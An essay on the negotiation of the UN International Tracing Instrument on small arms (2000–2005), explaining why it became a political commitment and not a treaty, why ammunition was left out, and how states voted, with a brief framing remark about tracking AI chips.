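# The negotiation of the International Tracing Instrument: why it is not a treaty, why it omits ammunition, and what this suggests for AI chips

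## How the tracing instrument was negotiated, 2000–2005

The International Tracing Instrument is an agreement among all member states of the United Nations about small arms and light weapons, meaning weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, such as pistols, rifles, machine guns, mortars and portable missile launchers. Governments agree to have each weapon marked, to keep records of it, and to help one another find out where an illicit weapon came from. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement in December 2005, after six weeks of formal negotiation spread over a year. Many of the governments and campaigners who had pressed for it were disappointed that it is not a treaty and does not cover ammunition.

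Governments that wanted to track individual AI chips, the processors that train and run AI systems, would also have to decide whether the duties are legally binding and which parts of the product they cover. The diplomats of 2005 were not considering AI chips, so any lesson for chips is an inference from their case.

### Tracing, political commitments and working groups

When police seize a rifle from a smuggler, they can read the maker's name, country of manufacture and serial number on it and ask that country's authorities who bought it. If those authorities find in the factory's records that the rifle was sold to a dealer abroad, the police ask the dealer's government the same question, and so on until the records show a theft or an illegal sale, or run out. According to *Marking and Tracing* (2021), a guide from the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), a coalition of campaign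 groups, most illicit weapons start out as legal products, and tracing aims to find the last legitimate owner, whom the authorities might then hold to account. Tracing needs a readable mark on the weapon, a record linking the mark to a buyer, and a foreign government willing to answer.

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) defines tracing as the "systematic tracking" of illicit weapons from the point of manufacture or import "through the lines of supply to the point at which they became illicit". An earlier version of the definition assumed that a trace would normally end with the last person or group to possess the weapon. The negotiators dropped that assumption because they thought such traces might be the exception.

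A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. A political commitment is a text that states agree to follow without taking on any legal obligation. A government that ignores one has broken its word, and others may criticize it, but it has not broken international law. In 2001 the UN produced both kinds of agreement on small arms. The Firearms Protocol, which covers firearms, their parts and components, and ammunition, is a treaty. The Programme of Action, against the illicit trade in small arms, is a political commitment. Delegates to the tracing talks called the choice between the two the question of the instrument's "character", meaning its legal form.

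An Open-ended Working Group negotiated the instrument. "Open-ended" means that any UN member could take part. *Key report on illicit weapons gives guidelines on tracing and information exchange*, a UN News item, mistakenly credits the draft to a "15-member panel", but 106 states attended the group's opening session. The group made its final decisions by consensus, meaning that it held no vote and no delegation objected.

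The fullest published account of the talks is *Connecting the Dots*, Glenn McDonald's chapter in the 2006 yearbook of the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva. McDonald reportedly advised the chairman, which would explain his close knowledge of the drafts but is also a reason to check his account where possible. The chairman was a Swiss ambassador, and the Swiss foreign ministry helps fund the Survey, as Parker and Wilson (2014) acknowledge in *A Diplomat's Guide to the UN Small Arms Process*. UN documents confirm the chapter's dates and its quotations from the mandate. There are far fewer sources for checking its description of the 2005 meetings, because the working group had by then sent the outside observers away.

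### The Franco-Swiss initiative and the Programme of Action

In 1997, a UN panel of experts recommended a study of marking small arms. That same year, the Organization of American States included standards on marking, records and tracing in its firearms convention. In March 2000, France and Switzerland sent the UN a six-page "food-for-thought paper" on marking, identifying and controlling small arms, intended for a conference planned for the following year. The library entry for the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 2000/03/01 from the Permanent Mission of France* (2000) shows that Switzerland, not yet a UN member, sent its copy through an observer mission. Four years later, a Swiss diplomat chaired the negotiations.

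By 2001 the two governments had a definite plan. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland and France call for new controls on small arms*, every small arm in the world would receive a serial number and a date at manufacture, every country would set up a system of records, and any weapon without proper markings would have to be marked or destroyed. Raimond Kunz, the Swiss ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva, told Swissinfo that the convention was aimed mainly at mortars, grenade launchers and assault rifles, not at hunting weapons and small-calibre handguns. A convention is a treaty, so the Swiss began with the aim of a legally binding text.

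Private groups also contributed to the debate. GRIP, a research organisation in Brussels, published a long study in 2000 that argued for international measures. The World Forum on the Future of Sport Shooting Activities, which represents gun owners and makers, gave its views on marking. International Alert (2000), a peacebuilding charity, proposed that the Firearms Protocol, still under negotiation, make it possible to trace guns linked to organised crime, and that the 2001 conference set up a parallel arrangement for the arms that contribute to wider proliferation.

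The conference met in New York from 9 to 20 July 2001. Halfway through, the French minister Charles Josselin told reporters that France and Switzerland wanted a mechanism to identify supply routes "in a cooperative and confidential manner" (United Nations, *Press Conference on Small Arms by French Minister*, 2001). Many delegations wanted the conference to call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument. But the Programme of Action recommended only that the UN study "the feasibility of developing" an instrument, and did not suggest that it should be legally binding.

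### The expert group and the mandate

A Group of Governmental Experts, a small body of officials nominated by governments, carried out the feasibility study. The General Assembly created the group in December 2001, and it met three times between July 2002 and June 2003. The Security Council publicly welcomed the group in October 2002 (United Nations, 2003). The Small Arms Survey and the UN's disarmament research institute presented a joint technical study to the experts, who also heard from GRIP, the Quaker office in Geneva and the sport shooters' forum.

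In July 2003 the experts unanimously reported that a tracing instrument was desirable and feasible. The summary in the United Nations' *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2003) also records their recommendation that the General Assembly decide on negotiations at its next session. The experts left two matters unsettled because they could not agree on them.

One gap in the experts' report was legal form. Some members refused to endorse a recommendation for a legal text, so the experts wrote that the character of the instrument "will be determined in the course of negotiations". The other gap was ammunition. The experts listed ammunition and explosives in their section on definitions and called them part of the small arms problem, but did not mention them in their chapters on marking, record-keeping and tracing, or in their conclusions. Delegates who later wanted the instrument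 to cover ammunition could cite the definitions but had no technical groundwork to build on, and marking a cartridge raises questions that marking a rifle does not. According to the Small Arms Survey chapter, the two gaps "would haunt" the working group throughout its life, and the record of the following two years supports that judgement.

Colombia, Japan and South Africa sponsored the resolution that turned the report into a mandate for negotiations. Their first draft, published as a UN General Assembly document, already contains the experts' sentence on the instrument's character, so the sponsors took the evasion from the report rather than arriving at it in late bargaining. The First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, approved the revised draft by 162 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. According to a United Nations press release, the committee usually passed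 this annual resolution without a vote. The draft also convened a review conference and arranged consultations on arms brokers, so the vote alone does not show that the United States objected to tracing talks. The full Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 23 December 2003, according to the library record of the UN General Assembly's *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2003).

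Resolution 58/241, printed as the UN General Assembly's *The illicit trade in small arms and light weapons* (2004), is short, and the wording of its mandate mattered a good deal. In it the Assembly:

- determined that an instrument to identify and trace illicit small arms and light weapons was feasible;
- noted that the instrument's character "will be determined in the course of negotiations";
- asked that the instrument be consistent with existing commitments and take into account "the national security and legal interests of States";
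- set up the working group, with three sessions of two weeks each.

The words "ammunition" and "explosives" do not appear in the resolution, which left delegates to argue over whether "small arms and light weapons" included the cartridges they fire. Governments had failed to agree on either question in 2001 or 2003, and they now passed both to a larger body with a fixed deadline and no instructions.

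### Two sessions of preparation

The working group met in New York on 3 and 4 February 2004 to organise its work and elected Ambassador Anton Thalmann of Switzerland as chairman. It took its rules of procedure from the 2001 conference. Thirteen states supplied vice-chairs, including all three sponsors of the resolution.

Before the first full session, Thalmann circulated a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic text that commits nobody. He based it mainly on the expert report, listed the practices governments already agreed on and the issues they did not, and offered it as a starting point.

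Delegates had no draft text at the session of 14 to 25 June 2004, so it was not yet strictly a negotiation. *Assistance to States for curbing illicit traffic in small arms*, a 2004 report by the UN Secretary-General, counts nineteen plenary meetings. Five were for general statements, one for the character of the instrument and two for presentations by international and regional organisations. The rest covered marking, record-keeping and cooperation in turn. The meeting on character, on 16 June, immediately exposed a sharp split. Thalmann steered later meetings away from it with questionnaires on practical details, and the answers gave him material for a draft.

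At the same session, the working group closed all its remaining meetings to non-governmental organisations. The UN had accredited 62 of them. They had attended for four days, and on 17 June the International Action Network on Small Arms and the sport shooters' forum had each presented recommendations. The campaigners had asked that both they and the gun lobby be allowed to stay as observers, a rare point on which the two camps' interests coincided. McDonald's chapter is the source for the closure. The Secretary-General's paragraphs on the session give the number of accredited organisations but do not mention that they were excluded.

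Despite their exclusion, industry groups and campaigners lobbied delegates in the corridors, handed out position papers and held lunchtime briefings during the first two sessions. A few governments also included experts from industry or the campaign side in their delegations. Even so, McDonald concludes that the final text owed little to either camp, although private groups had helped to put tracing on the agenda. His conclusion is plausible because the campaigners lost on both of the main questions, but it is hard to test because many states already held the campaigners' views.

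In early September 2004, Thalmann met Interpol officials in Lyon to discuss how the organisation could support the instrument. In mid-October he consulted member states on the points where agreement looked least likely, and in December he circulated his first draft.

Delegates worked through that draft at the second session, from 24 January to 4 February 2005. They argued about legal form again and came no closer to agreement. In the second week Thalmann gave them a revised draft that incorporated their comments and written proposals. After more discussion he prepared a third draft, which governments received in mid-April.

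In all three drafts, Thalmann left the legal form open, choosing wording that would suit either a treaty or a political text as far as possible. He also kept provisions on ammunition, over the objections of states that said it lay outside the mandate. He repeatedly assured delegates that he had preserved the standards they had already accepted in the Firearms Protocol, the Programme of Action and the expert report. The drafts also left room for technical annexes containing voluntary best practice on marking and records, a model job description for each country's contact point, and standard forms for tracing requests and replies. Several states submitted texts for the annexes. Others insisted that the whole group first agree on the contents, whether or not they were voluntary, and the group dropped the annexes at the final session.

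### June 2005

The third session opened on 6 June 2005, eleven days before the mandate expired. Thalmann did not let delegates write their own amendments into the draft or put square brackets around disputed text, as they do in many UN negotiations, which makes the document longer as talks go on. The group read his draft repeatedly and provisionally adopted paragraphs when nobody objected, while the UN secretariat circulated a daily list of what delegates had settled.

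Around the middle weekend he took the four hardest subjects out of the main meeting and gave each to a delegation to broker:

| Subject | Facilitator |
|---|---|
| Marking weapons when a country imports them | Belgium |
| Definition of small arms and light weapons | Brazil |
| Legal form | India |
| Ammunition | South Africa |

All four countries already held vice-chair positions. For smaller disputes, Thalmann asked interested states to draft wording together, and in the second week he named particular delegations as "focal points" for individual paragraphs.

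Brazil had the most success, with a compromise on which weapons the instrument would cover. Delegates disagreed on whether to start from the 1997 expert panel's definition or the Firearms Protocol's, and on whether to limit the instrument to weapons "manufactured to military specifications". Opponents of the limit pointed out that it would exclude most civilian guns and make the instrument useless against crime. Brazil's compromise combined the two definitions and moved the military phrase to the preamble, preceded by "including but not limited to". The resulting definition was also broader than the Protocol's, covering crew-served weapons and shoulder-launched missiles. Kunz's idea of a convention aimed chiefly at military weapons had by now disappeared.

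The facilitators reported on Thursday 16 June that a definition was within reach, but that states remained far apart on import marking, ammunition and legal form. States had also begun to argue over whether UN peacekeeping missions could ask for traces. That evening Thalmann issued a "package proposal", a single set of compromises built largely from wording that the facilitators and focal points had developed. It covered every open issue except legal form, on which he saw no middle position to offer.

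The group began Friday 17 June by discussing legal form again. Most states still wanted a treaty. One state could not accept a legal instrument, and others stressed the need for consensus, which in practice meant a political text. A few suggested for the first time that the General Assembly should decide. If the group had agreed, it would have ended its work by passing the question on, as the experts had in 2003.

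When the final meeting began that afternoon, much of the text was still unsettled and failure looked possible. Under pressure from the deadline, delegates accepted most of Thalmann's package before he suspended the meeting at the end of the afternoon. That evening they settled import marking, with a weaker duty than the Protocol's, and referred peacekeeping to further study within the UN. They took ammunition out of the instrument in return for a recommendation that the UN deal with it in a separate process. Late that night they adopted the last paragraphs and agreed that the instrument would be political, as supporters of a treaty gave way to save what the group had already achieved. The working group adopted its report by consensus. The work had taken 58 meetings, according to UN News.

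### Adoption and contents

In October 2005 the First Committee considered a one-sentence draft decision on the negotiated instrument. The draft's sponsors, listed in the UN General Assembly's *International instrument to enable States to identify and trace*, included the United States, which two years earlier had cast the only vote against the resolution that launched the talks. The vote was 145 in favour and none against, with 25 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). The General Assembly adopted the instrument on 8 December 2005 as decision 60/519.

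The United Nations' release on that day's business, *General Assembly Adopts Protocol Expanding Legal Protection for Workers*, leads with a new treaty text on the safety of UN and aid personnel, which states could sign at UN headquarters for twelve months from January 2006. The tracing instrument, covered further down, needed no signatures and applied to every member state as soon as it was adopted. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs later credited the outcome to its own campaign for better marking since 2000. That is fair as far as the origin of the idea goes, though the department had once been working towards a convention.

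The adopted text has nine preambular paragraphs and 38 numbered ones. States undertake to require a unique mark on every small arm and light weapon at manufacture. The mark gives the maker, the country and a serial number, or uses symbols and codes from which other states can identify the country. States also undertake to require import marks "to the extent possible", to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records for at least 20, and to answer one another's tracing requests promptly, though they may delay, limit or refuse a reply on grounds the instrument lists. Each state names a national contact point, puts the necessary laws in place and reports to the Secretary-General every two years. Interpol and the UN secretariat assist; the delegates had shown almost no interest in a new institution. The text uses "will" throughout, where the Firearms Protocol uses "shall",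 and has no clauses on signature, ratification or entry into force. In the last paragraph, states promise to review the implementation and "future development" of the instrument at the conferences that review the Programme of Action, where supporters of a treaty can raise the matter again.

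## Why most states wanted a treaty

Most of the governments that accepted a political text on the night of 17 June 2005 would have preferred a treaty. In the Small Arms Survey chapter, McDonald identifies three groups that declared support for one: the European Union with ten associated states, the Latin American and Caribbean countries, and the sub-Saharan African countries. Together they made up well over a hundred of the UN's 191 members, though not all sent delegates to the talks.

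Some governments outside those groups agreed with them. In the First Committee's debate on 13 October 2005, India, whose diplomats had brokered the June talks on legal form, said it would have preferred a binding instrument, and Iraq wanted governments to move towards one, according to the UN press summary *Hears Introduction of Draft Texts On Tracing Small Arms* (2005).

Nobody knows how many governments opposed a treaty, because no delegation called a vote on the question in the working group. The United States objected from the first session to the last. Egypt, Israel and Japan sometimes leaned the same way, but less firmly. Other governments may have been content to let the United States object for them. China, for example, welcomed the finished text in October as important progress, and the press summary of its speech includes no complaint about legal form. The majority in favour of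 a treaty is therefore a majority of declared positions, some of which blocs took on their members' behalf.

### The case for binding law

McDonald lists the arguments for a treaty without saying which governments made them. Several of these arguments came up again in the First Committee that October, where the speakers are on record.

Supporters said governments would feel a stronger duty to follow a treaty than a political text. Opponents replied that a political text could work just as well if its commitments were precise and governments had the will to carry them out. A political text can be as precise as a treaty, since a commitment to keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years is equally clear in either. But the argument about political will was less convincing, since supporters presumably wanted a legal duty because they doubted that governments had that will.

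Supporters also argued that states would comply only with a legal text, and that only a legal text could be enforced. Sylvester Rowe of Sierra Leone told the committee that political declarations alone could not deal with something illicit. He said it needed tough laws, which had to be international because the trade was international. Jamaica's delegate said that the main burden should fall on the states that produce small arms, and that the instrument did not put strong enough obligations on them. A country that imports its guns, legally or otherwise, depends on the country that made them to identify the first buyer.

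Opponents again answered that producers could keep a clear political promise if they chose to. Supporters seem never to have said who would enforce a treaty. Delegates had shown almost no interest in a new institution, so a treaty would also have depended largely on governments pressing one another. Its advantage would have been that Jamaica could accuse a producer that did not reply of breaking the law.

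Some delegations also argued that governments needed a legal instrument to change their national laws and practices. A ministry that wants a new law on gun records has a stronger case if it can tell parliament that a treaty requires one. Opponents answered that states could change their laws without a treaty, and the adopted text does commit them to putting the necessary laws in place. Here too the answer assumes a willing government, and it offers little to a ministry whose parliament is reluctant. But ratifying a treaty can be slow. Rowe himself said that Sierra Leone had been slow to ratify existing agreements because its parliament had faced so much legislation since the end of the rebel war.

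Supporters of a treaty also feared that if tracing ended in a political text, later negotiations would too. The tracing instrument was the first agreement states had negotiated as a follow-up to the Programme of Action, and governments already expected talks on brokers, the middlemen who arrange arms deals, and possibly on arms transfers in general. Uruguay, speaking for the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, called the result a "very delicate precedent" for talks on brokering, in the words of the UN summary. Opponents also appealed to precedent, pointing out that the Programme of Action was itself political. They could add that a precise political text that governments followed would be a better model for later talks than a treaty that many of them ignored. The supporters' fear was still reasonable, since a delegation that had resisted a treaty once could cite the tracing instrument the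 next time.

Supporters' last argument was that only a treaty would do justice to the scale of the problem, and that a political text would suggest weak commitment. Speaking for the EU, Britain said small arms had been the main instrument in regional conflicts that had killed almost 4 million people since 1990 and driven over 18 million from their homes. Opponents thought that what governments did with the text would matter more than its form. The EU moved some way towards this view in October. It regretted the lack of a treaty, but called the instrument "a positive signal" to the worst affected countries and said it would help reduce trafficking if states applied it with the necessary political will.

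McDonald judges that these arguments on both sides had little influence on delegations that already held a position. His own account of the talks supports this, since the division lasted from the first session to the final day.

### The votes of October and December 2005

Treaty supporters could speak again when the instrument went to the First Committee. Switzerland introduced the draft decision to adopt it on 13 October, and the committee voted 145 to none on 26 October, with 25 abstentions. The United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 20th meeting* (2005), names the states that abstained. Twenty-four were Latin American or Caribbean, including Colombia and Brazil, which had played a large part in the tracing talks. The other was Cambodia, which did not explain its vote.

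In the same region, Belize, Cuba, Dominica, Guyana, Haiti and Suriname voted in favour, although Guyana's delegate said that a legally binding text would have shown a stronger global commitment. No African or EU state abstained.

The General Assembly adopted the instrument on 8 December by 151 votes to none, again with 25 abstentions, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *2005 First Committee Resolutions* (2005). The journal's list of abstainers has Trinidad and Tobago in place of Cambodia. It also wrongly describes all 25 as MERCOSUR states, when only ten were members or associates.

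On 26 October the committee also considered a companion text, the annual resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, led by Japan, Colombia and South Africa. Paragraph 2 called on all states to implement the new instrument. The committee voted on that paragraph separately, with 162 states in favour, none against, and Jamaica and Mexico abstaining. It then approved the whole resolution without a vote.

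| | Adopting the instrument, 26 October | Paragraph 2, calling on states to implement it |
|---|---|---|
| MERCOSUR, its associates and the six states that joined its statement | All 16 abstained | In favour, except Mexico, which abstained |
| Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | Six abstained; the others that voted were in favour | In favour, except Jamaica, which abstained |
| European Union | All 25 in favour | All 25 in favour |
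| United States | In favour | Did not vote |

The American absence from the vote on paragraph 2 followed a procedural dispute with no obvious connection to tracing. The secretariat had just read out a statement on the cost of an expert group on brokering, which the same resolution would set up. The American delegate asked to postpone the vote so that he could study the statement. Sierra Leone's delegate cited a rule against interrupting a vote, and the chairman, Choi Young-jin of South Korea, ruled that the vote should go ahead. The American delegate then said he could not take part.

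### Why states that had joined the consensus abstained

All the protesting governments had chosen not to block the text in June. Uruguay's delegate explained most fully why they changed position, speaking for the four members of MERCOSUR and its six associates, with the support of Costa Rica, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua and Panama. These countries had stated an "unequivocal preference" for a legally binding instrument that also covered ammunition. He said they would abstain because this was consistent with both their aim of a binding instrument and their efforts to carry out what the working group had agreed. He also called on all states to implement the instrument in full.

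The abstaining governments' other votes that day suggest that he meant it. Of the 25 that abstained on adopting the instrument, 23 voted soon afterwards for the paragraph calling on everyone to implement it. Twelve of them also sponsored the resolution containing that paragraph, according to the United Nations verbatim record and sponsors' list (2005). They objected to the instrument's form and to what it left out, but they were willing to implement it.

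The difference in procedure probably matters as much as the speech. In June the working group decided by consensus, so any delegation that objected could have left it with no instrument. McDonald reports that treaty supporters gave way partly to keep what they had gained on substance and partly to preserve the habit of consensus in UN talks on small arms. In October the committee decided by majority and the draft was certain to pass, so a state could abstain to record a complaint without putting the text at risk. No delegate gave this as a reason, but it is consistent with nobody voting against.

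Latin American governments also had a regional reason to resist a weaker global text. Many were already parties to the 1997 inter-American firearms convention, a treaty that covers ammunition as well as weapons. Jamaica's delegate complained that her country now had to implement provisions that were "weaker and less prescriptive" than those it had already accepted, which would dilute its national law. The risk was more political than legal. A producer outside the convention could now point to an easier standard backed by the whole UN, but a political text cannot cancel a treaty obligation, and Uruguay's delegate said the instrument was compatible with the convention. Jamaica said it would carry out the instrument anyway and keep pressing for a binding one.

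CARICOM's members put the most stress on the harm done to small states. Speaking for them, the delegate of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines expressed "deep disappointment" and said that the spread of illicit weapons, mostly diverted from legal owners or sellers, threatened security and development in the region despite the governments' best efforts. CARICOM wanted firm obligations that would let states trace existing lines of supply and prevent new ones. The delegate called the inadequate instrument a starting point. Although she spoke for the whole group, Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent abstained, while other members voted in favour.

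Mexico went furthest, supporting Uruguay's statement but also abstaining on paragraph 2 because the paragraph did not mention the existing binding agreements on marking and tracing. Its delegate said that, as a party to both the Firearms Protocol and the inter-American convention, Mexico must not agree to texts that were not binding or that rested on "least common denominators". This position is hard to reconcile with Mexico's part in the June consensus. Johnson (2005), in *UN First Committee, Sombre and Divided*, interprets the two abstentions on paragraph 2 as a protest against the instrument's non-binding form. That is broadly right, but Mexico's stated objection was narrower. It had asked the sponsors to widen the paragraph to call on states to implement all the relevant agreements, especially the binding ones, and they had refused.

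### Why the EU voted in favour

The EU had wanted a treaty too. Speaking on its behalf, the British delegate John Freeman told the committee that the EU regretted the instrument's non-binding form and its lack of working provisions on ammunition and peacekeeping. All 25 EU members still voted for the draft decision, and all but Malta sponsored it.

Freeman appealed to the committee to adopt the instrument by consensus. He said the EU considered it an important step in carrying out the Programme of Action, hoped that states would strengthen the text at later review meetings, and would regret any break in consensus. Jordan joined the sponsors at the same meeting because, it said, the text was a step in the right direction and the talks had upheld the principle of consensus.

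African supporters of a treaty mostly made the same choice. Mali and Sierra Leone, which had both called for binding rules on 13 October, sponsored the draft decision. Mali's delegate described the political instrument as one more step and hoped it would lead to legally binding instruments.

Before the votes, Japan's delegate argued that no one had objected in June and that carrying out the instrument was "both possible and necessary" whatever its legal form. After the votes, France's delegate acknowledged the dissenting governments' fear that a non-binding text would set a bad precedent for their regions, but said that by breaking the consensus on small arms they were creating "a much more dangerous precedent" worldwide.

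The EU and the Latin American states wanted much the same thing from the tracing talks, and both hoped to return to the question at the review conferences. They disagreed over whether to protest in the meantime. The EU was counting on consensus for its next priorities, controls on brokers and on arms transfers. The Latin Americans thought that accepting this text quietly would make binding rules on those subjects less likely. Neither side could be sure it was right, and both had reasonable concerns.

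### The complaint that a minority imposed its will

The angriest speeches were about how the majority had lost. CARICOM blamed the "obstructive tactics of a very few delegations" and said their reasons were still unclear. Mexico's delegate praised Ambassador Thalmann's efforts as chairman but said the negotiations had often involved "the imposition of the will of the minority over that of the majority". Uruguay's delegate said that almost all delegations had said throughout the talks that they wanted a binding instrument.

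The complaint accurately describes the result. By the last morning only one state was saying outright that it could not accept a treaty, yet the instrument is not a treaty. Consensus gave both camps a veto, but it helped the opponents of a treaty because they could block one and lose little if the talks collapsed. Supporters could block a political text only by giving up the marking, record-keeping and tracing commitments they had spent a year negotiating.

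Mexico had the same problem again in October with its amendment to paragraph 2. Its delegate said the sponsors refused the change because Mexico could not guarantee that every member state would accept it, which he called "an irregular procedure indeed". This shows that the habit of consensus extended even to a committee that was free to vote and did so that afternoon.

But the majority was partly responsible for its defeat. No delegation called for a vote on legal form in the working group, and McDonald lists the wish to preserve consensus among treaty supporters' reasons for giving way. They could also have tried to make a treaty without the governments that objected. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines had done this in the 1990s, and by the end of 2005 their treaty had 147 parties, although the United States, Russia and India had still not joined.

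That approach was harder to apply to tracing. A government that joins the mine ban can destroy its own mines whether or not its neighbours do the same, but a government tracing a rifle needs an answer from the country that made it. A treaty without the main producers would have given Jamaica no legal claim on the states whose records it most needed.

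## Why the United States and a few others wanted a political text

Some arms producers would probably have stayed out of a tracing treaty, and the United States was the most important of them. Its delegates opposed a legally binding text at the first session and continued to oppose it until the talks ended. In October 2005 Sierra Leone's delegate was still asking the First Committee why some governments had been so reluctant, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.

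McDonald's chapter lists ten reasons that opponents of a treaty gave, but does not say which government gave which. US embassy cables sent to Washington in January and June 2005, later published by WikiLeaks, are more direct evidence of the American position. The diplomats mostly paraphrased their conversations, and the officials they met may have wanted to please a powerful ally. But the diplomats also reported that some of those officials disagreed with them.

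### How firm the opposition was

In January 2005, days before the second session, US embassies delivered a demarche, a formal message from one government to another. According to US Embassy Helsinki's *Finland* (2005), the diplomats told the Finnish foreign ministry that a legally binding text and the inclusion of ammunition were "red lines" for the United States. The embassies approached governments again just before the third session. In US Embassy Cairo's *Egypt Shares USG Goals on LA/SW Marking and Tracing Negotiations* (2005), the diplomats expressed more than a preference when they wrote of "our inability to agree to a legally binding document".

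The Helsinki cable gives one American reason, that too little negotiating time remained for a legally binding text. The Cairo cable gives none. The cables offer little support for the obvious guess that domestic gun politics was a deeper motive. According to US Embassy Paris' *SA/LW Negotiations on Marking and Tracing* (2005), Jean-François Guillaume, the French official in charge of small arms, told the Americans in June that his ministry knew of US lobbies against registration. But he was talking about tracking civilian guns, not about legal form, and he was giving a French view of American politics.

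Another possible explanation is that the United States disliked new international commitments in general. Johnson (2005), in *Enhanced Participation and Politicking*, counts about 22 resolutions and decisions that it voted against in the First Committee that autumn. It was alone in opposing several of them, including one on the humanitarian harm that small arms cause. Johnson blames the Bush administration's belief in American exceptionalism. That would fit the US refusal of a tracing treaty, but her evidence comes from votes on other subjects.

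Even close allies of the United States disagreed with it at first. Australia told the first session that it supported a legally binding instrument, which it said would reinforce both the Programme of Action and the Firearms Protocol (Tesch 2004, *Open-Ended Working Group to Enable States to Identify and Trace*).

Egypt opposed legally binding language more firmly than its statements in New York suggested. McDonald found those statements hesitant and ambiguous, but in private the foreign ministry's arms control director, Adel Ibrahim, told the Americans that their positions matched Egypt's. When Thalmann visited Cairo, the Egyptians had told him that the "legally binding language" in a draft was unacceptable, and they had brought the defence and interior ministries into the meetings to show that their position would not change. Ibrahim said that other countries, producers in particular, held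 similar views. He asked the United States to negotiate aggressively and not "leave Egypt isolated", a concern that may explain Egypt's hesitant tone in New York.

For Israel and Japan, the evidence is a single sentence in which McDonald groups them with Egypt. Japan argued in October that states could carry out the instrument whatever its legal form, which suggests that it did not feel strongly about the form.

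### Immediate effect and universal coverage

A treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it, so opponents of a treaty argued that a political text would take effect sooner. The history of the Firearms Protocol supports their argument. The General Assembly adopted the Protocol in May 2001, and it needed 40 ratifications. It entered into force on 3 July 2005, more than four years after its adoption and just over two weeks after the tracing talks ended. The tracing instrument took effect within six months of the last negotiating session.

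Supporters of a treaty could reply that a text can take effect before states are ready for it. McDonald reports that in the autumn of 2005, weeks before the instrument applied to them, many states had not worked out how to bring their laws and practices into line with it. Governments often do that work before they ratify a treaty, so some of the delay before a treaty takes effect is preparation. Negotiators can also shorten the wait by requiring fewer ratifications.

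The better argument was that a political text agreed to by all states would apply to every UN member, including every producer. Even supporters of a treaty accepted that this mattered. Norbert Hack, who was to represent Austria at the final session, told US diplomats that he saw no flexibility in the EU's demand for a treaty. According to US Embassy Vienna's *Demarche to Austria* (2005), he also agreed that an instrument without all the participants, especially the United States, would be "worthless".

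That was an exaggeration. Austria, Germany and Brazil all make guns for export, and all three belonged to blocs that wanted a treaty, so a treaty without the United States would still have bound some important producers. But it would not have helped a Caribbean police force trace an American pistol it had seized.

Laura Kansikas-Debraise, the Finnish official who received the January demarche, said EU governments would carry out the instrument whether it was legal or political, but that many other countries did see a difference and would be less likely to act on a political text. If she was right, a treaty would have changed little for the governments keenest on tracing, which would have acted anyway, or for the United States, which would not have joined. It would have mattered for governments that would have signed a treaty and taken it more seriously than a political commitment. Nobody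 in 2005 could say how many there were. The case for a political text depends on that number being small, or on the American commitment being worth more than the extra action a treaty would have drawn from those governments.

### Whether a treaty would have weakened the commitments

Opponents also said that states would promise less in a legal text than in a political one. The talks on record-keeping give this some support. Hack agreed with the Americans that keeping records for 30 years was unrealistic and thought ten years might be better, while the French could accept either figure. Governments that had wanted a much shorter period still accepted 30 years for manufacturing records in a political text. No source shows that they would have refused it in a treaty, but they would probably have fought it harder.

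Import marking is evidence against the argument, since the Firearms Protocol, a treaty, has a stricter rule on it than the political instrument does. McDonald reports that many countries worried about the cost.

A government that disliked the Protocol's rule could decline to join the Protocol, but it could avoid the tracing instrument only by blocking it. The instrument's text therefore had to satisfy the countries worried about cost. The universal coverage that opponents of a treaty praised was thus one cause of the weaker wording, so their two best arguments conflict on this point.

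### Revision, precedent, ratification and time

A political text should be easier to revise than a treaty, since governments can change it by a decision and need not ratify an amendment. This matters for marking, because gun makers change their designs and materials. The results so far are modest. According to the Small Arms Survey's *Precedent in the making*, a 2011 UN meeting of government experts produced a recommendation for a technical committee to draft advice on marking in light of new weapon designs. Such advice would add to the instrument without changing it. As long as governments revise the text by consensus, any one of them can still block a change, so the political form removes only the wait for ratifications.

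Opponents of a binding instrument also argued that it should be political because the Programme of Action was, and the talks were part of carrying out the programme. They added that the programme had already shown that governments could cooperate without legal duties. But the programme was only four years old, and the resolution that set up the working group had expressly left legal form to the negotiators. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Small Arms and Human Security Bulletin* (2005), Switzerland told a UN meeting in July 2005 that the programme was "only a starting point" whose loosely worded provisions needed further norms or mechanisms, which suggests that a follow-up text should be firmer than the programme.

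Hack also feared that many countries would treat a political text as a substitute for the Firearms Protocol and not ratify the Protocol. This was a reasonable worry in June 2005, when the Protocol had only just gathered enough ratifications to take effect and, according to Parltrack, six EU members had not signed it. The Protocol now has about 120 parties, roughly three times as many as in June 2005, though the instrument may have discouraged some governments from joining.

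Some states also said that a treaty would be hard for them to ratify, though McDonald does not name them. Ratification would have been difficult for the United States, because its constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In 2005 the Senate had still not approved the inter-American firearms convention, eight years after the United States signed it. There is no evidence that American delegates gave this difficulty as their reason for wanting a political text.

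Supporters of a treaty could answer that a government unable to ratify it need not join, and that one country's legislature should not decide the form of an agreement for everyone else. That is fair in principle, but it does not help a country that needs the absent government's records.

Finally, opponents of a treaty said that the working group's six weeks were not enough to negotiate one. Kansikas-Debraise agreed with the Americans in January that too little time remained for a treaty, although her government officially wanted one. According to the United Nations, the Philippines told the Security Council in February that the question of whether the text would be binding was the key to finishing the talks early.

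But the Americans' own talking points weaken this argument. According to US Embassy Dublin's *Irish Response to SA/LW Marking and Tracing Demarche* (2005), the talking points described Thalmann's draft as already commensurate with a legally binding agreement. If so, turning it into a treaty would have taken less work than opponents implied. Adrian McDaid, who represented Ireland, rejected the description because Thalmann had deliberately left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. A treaty would still have needed clauses on ratification and entry into force, and many governments would have wanted their lawyers to review the whole text again. Delegates could have asked the General Assembly for another session, but more time would probably not have changed the US position, since the United States had already opposed a treaty at the first session, a year before the talks ended.

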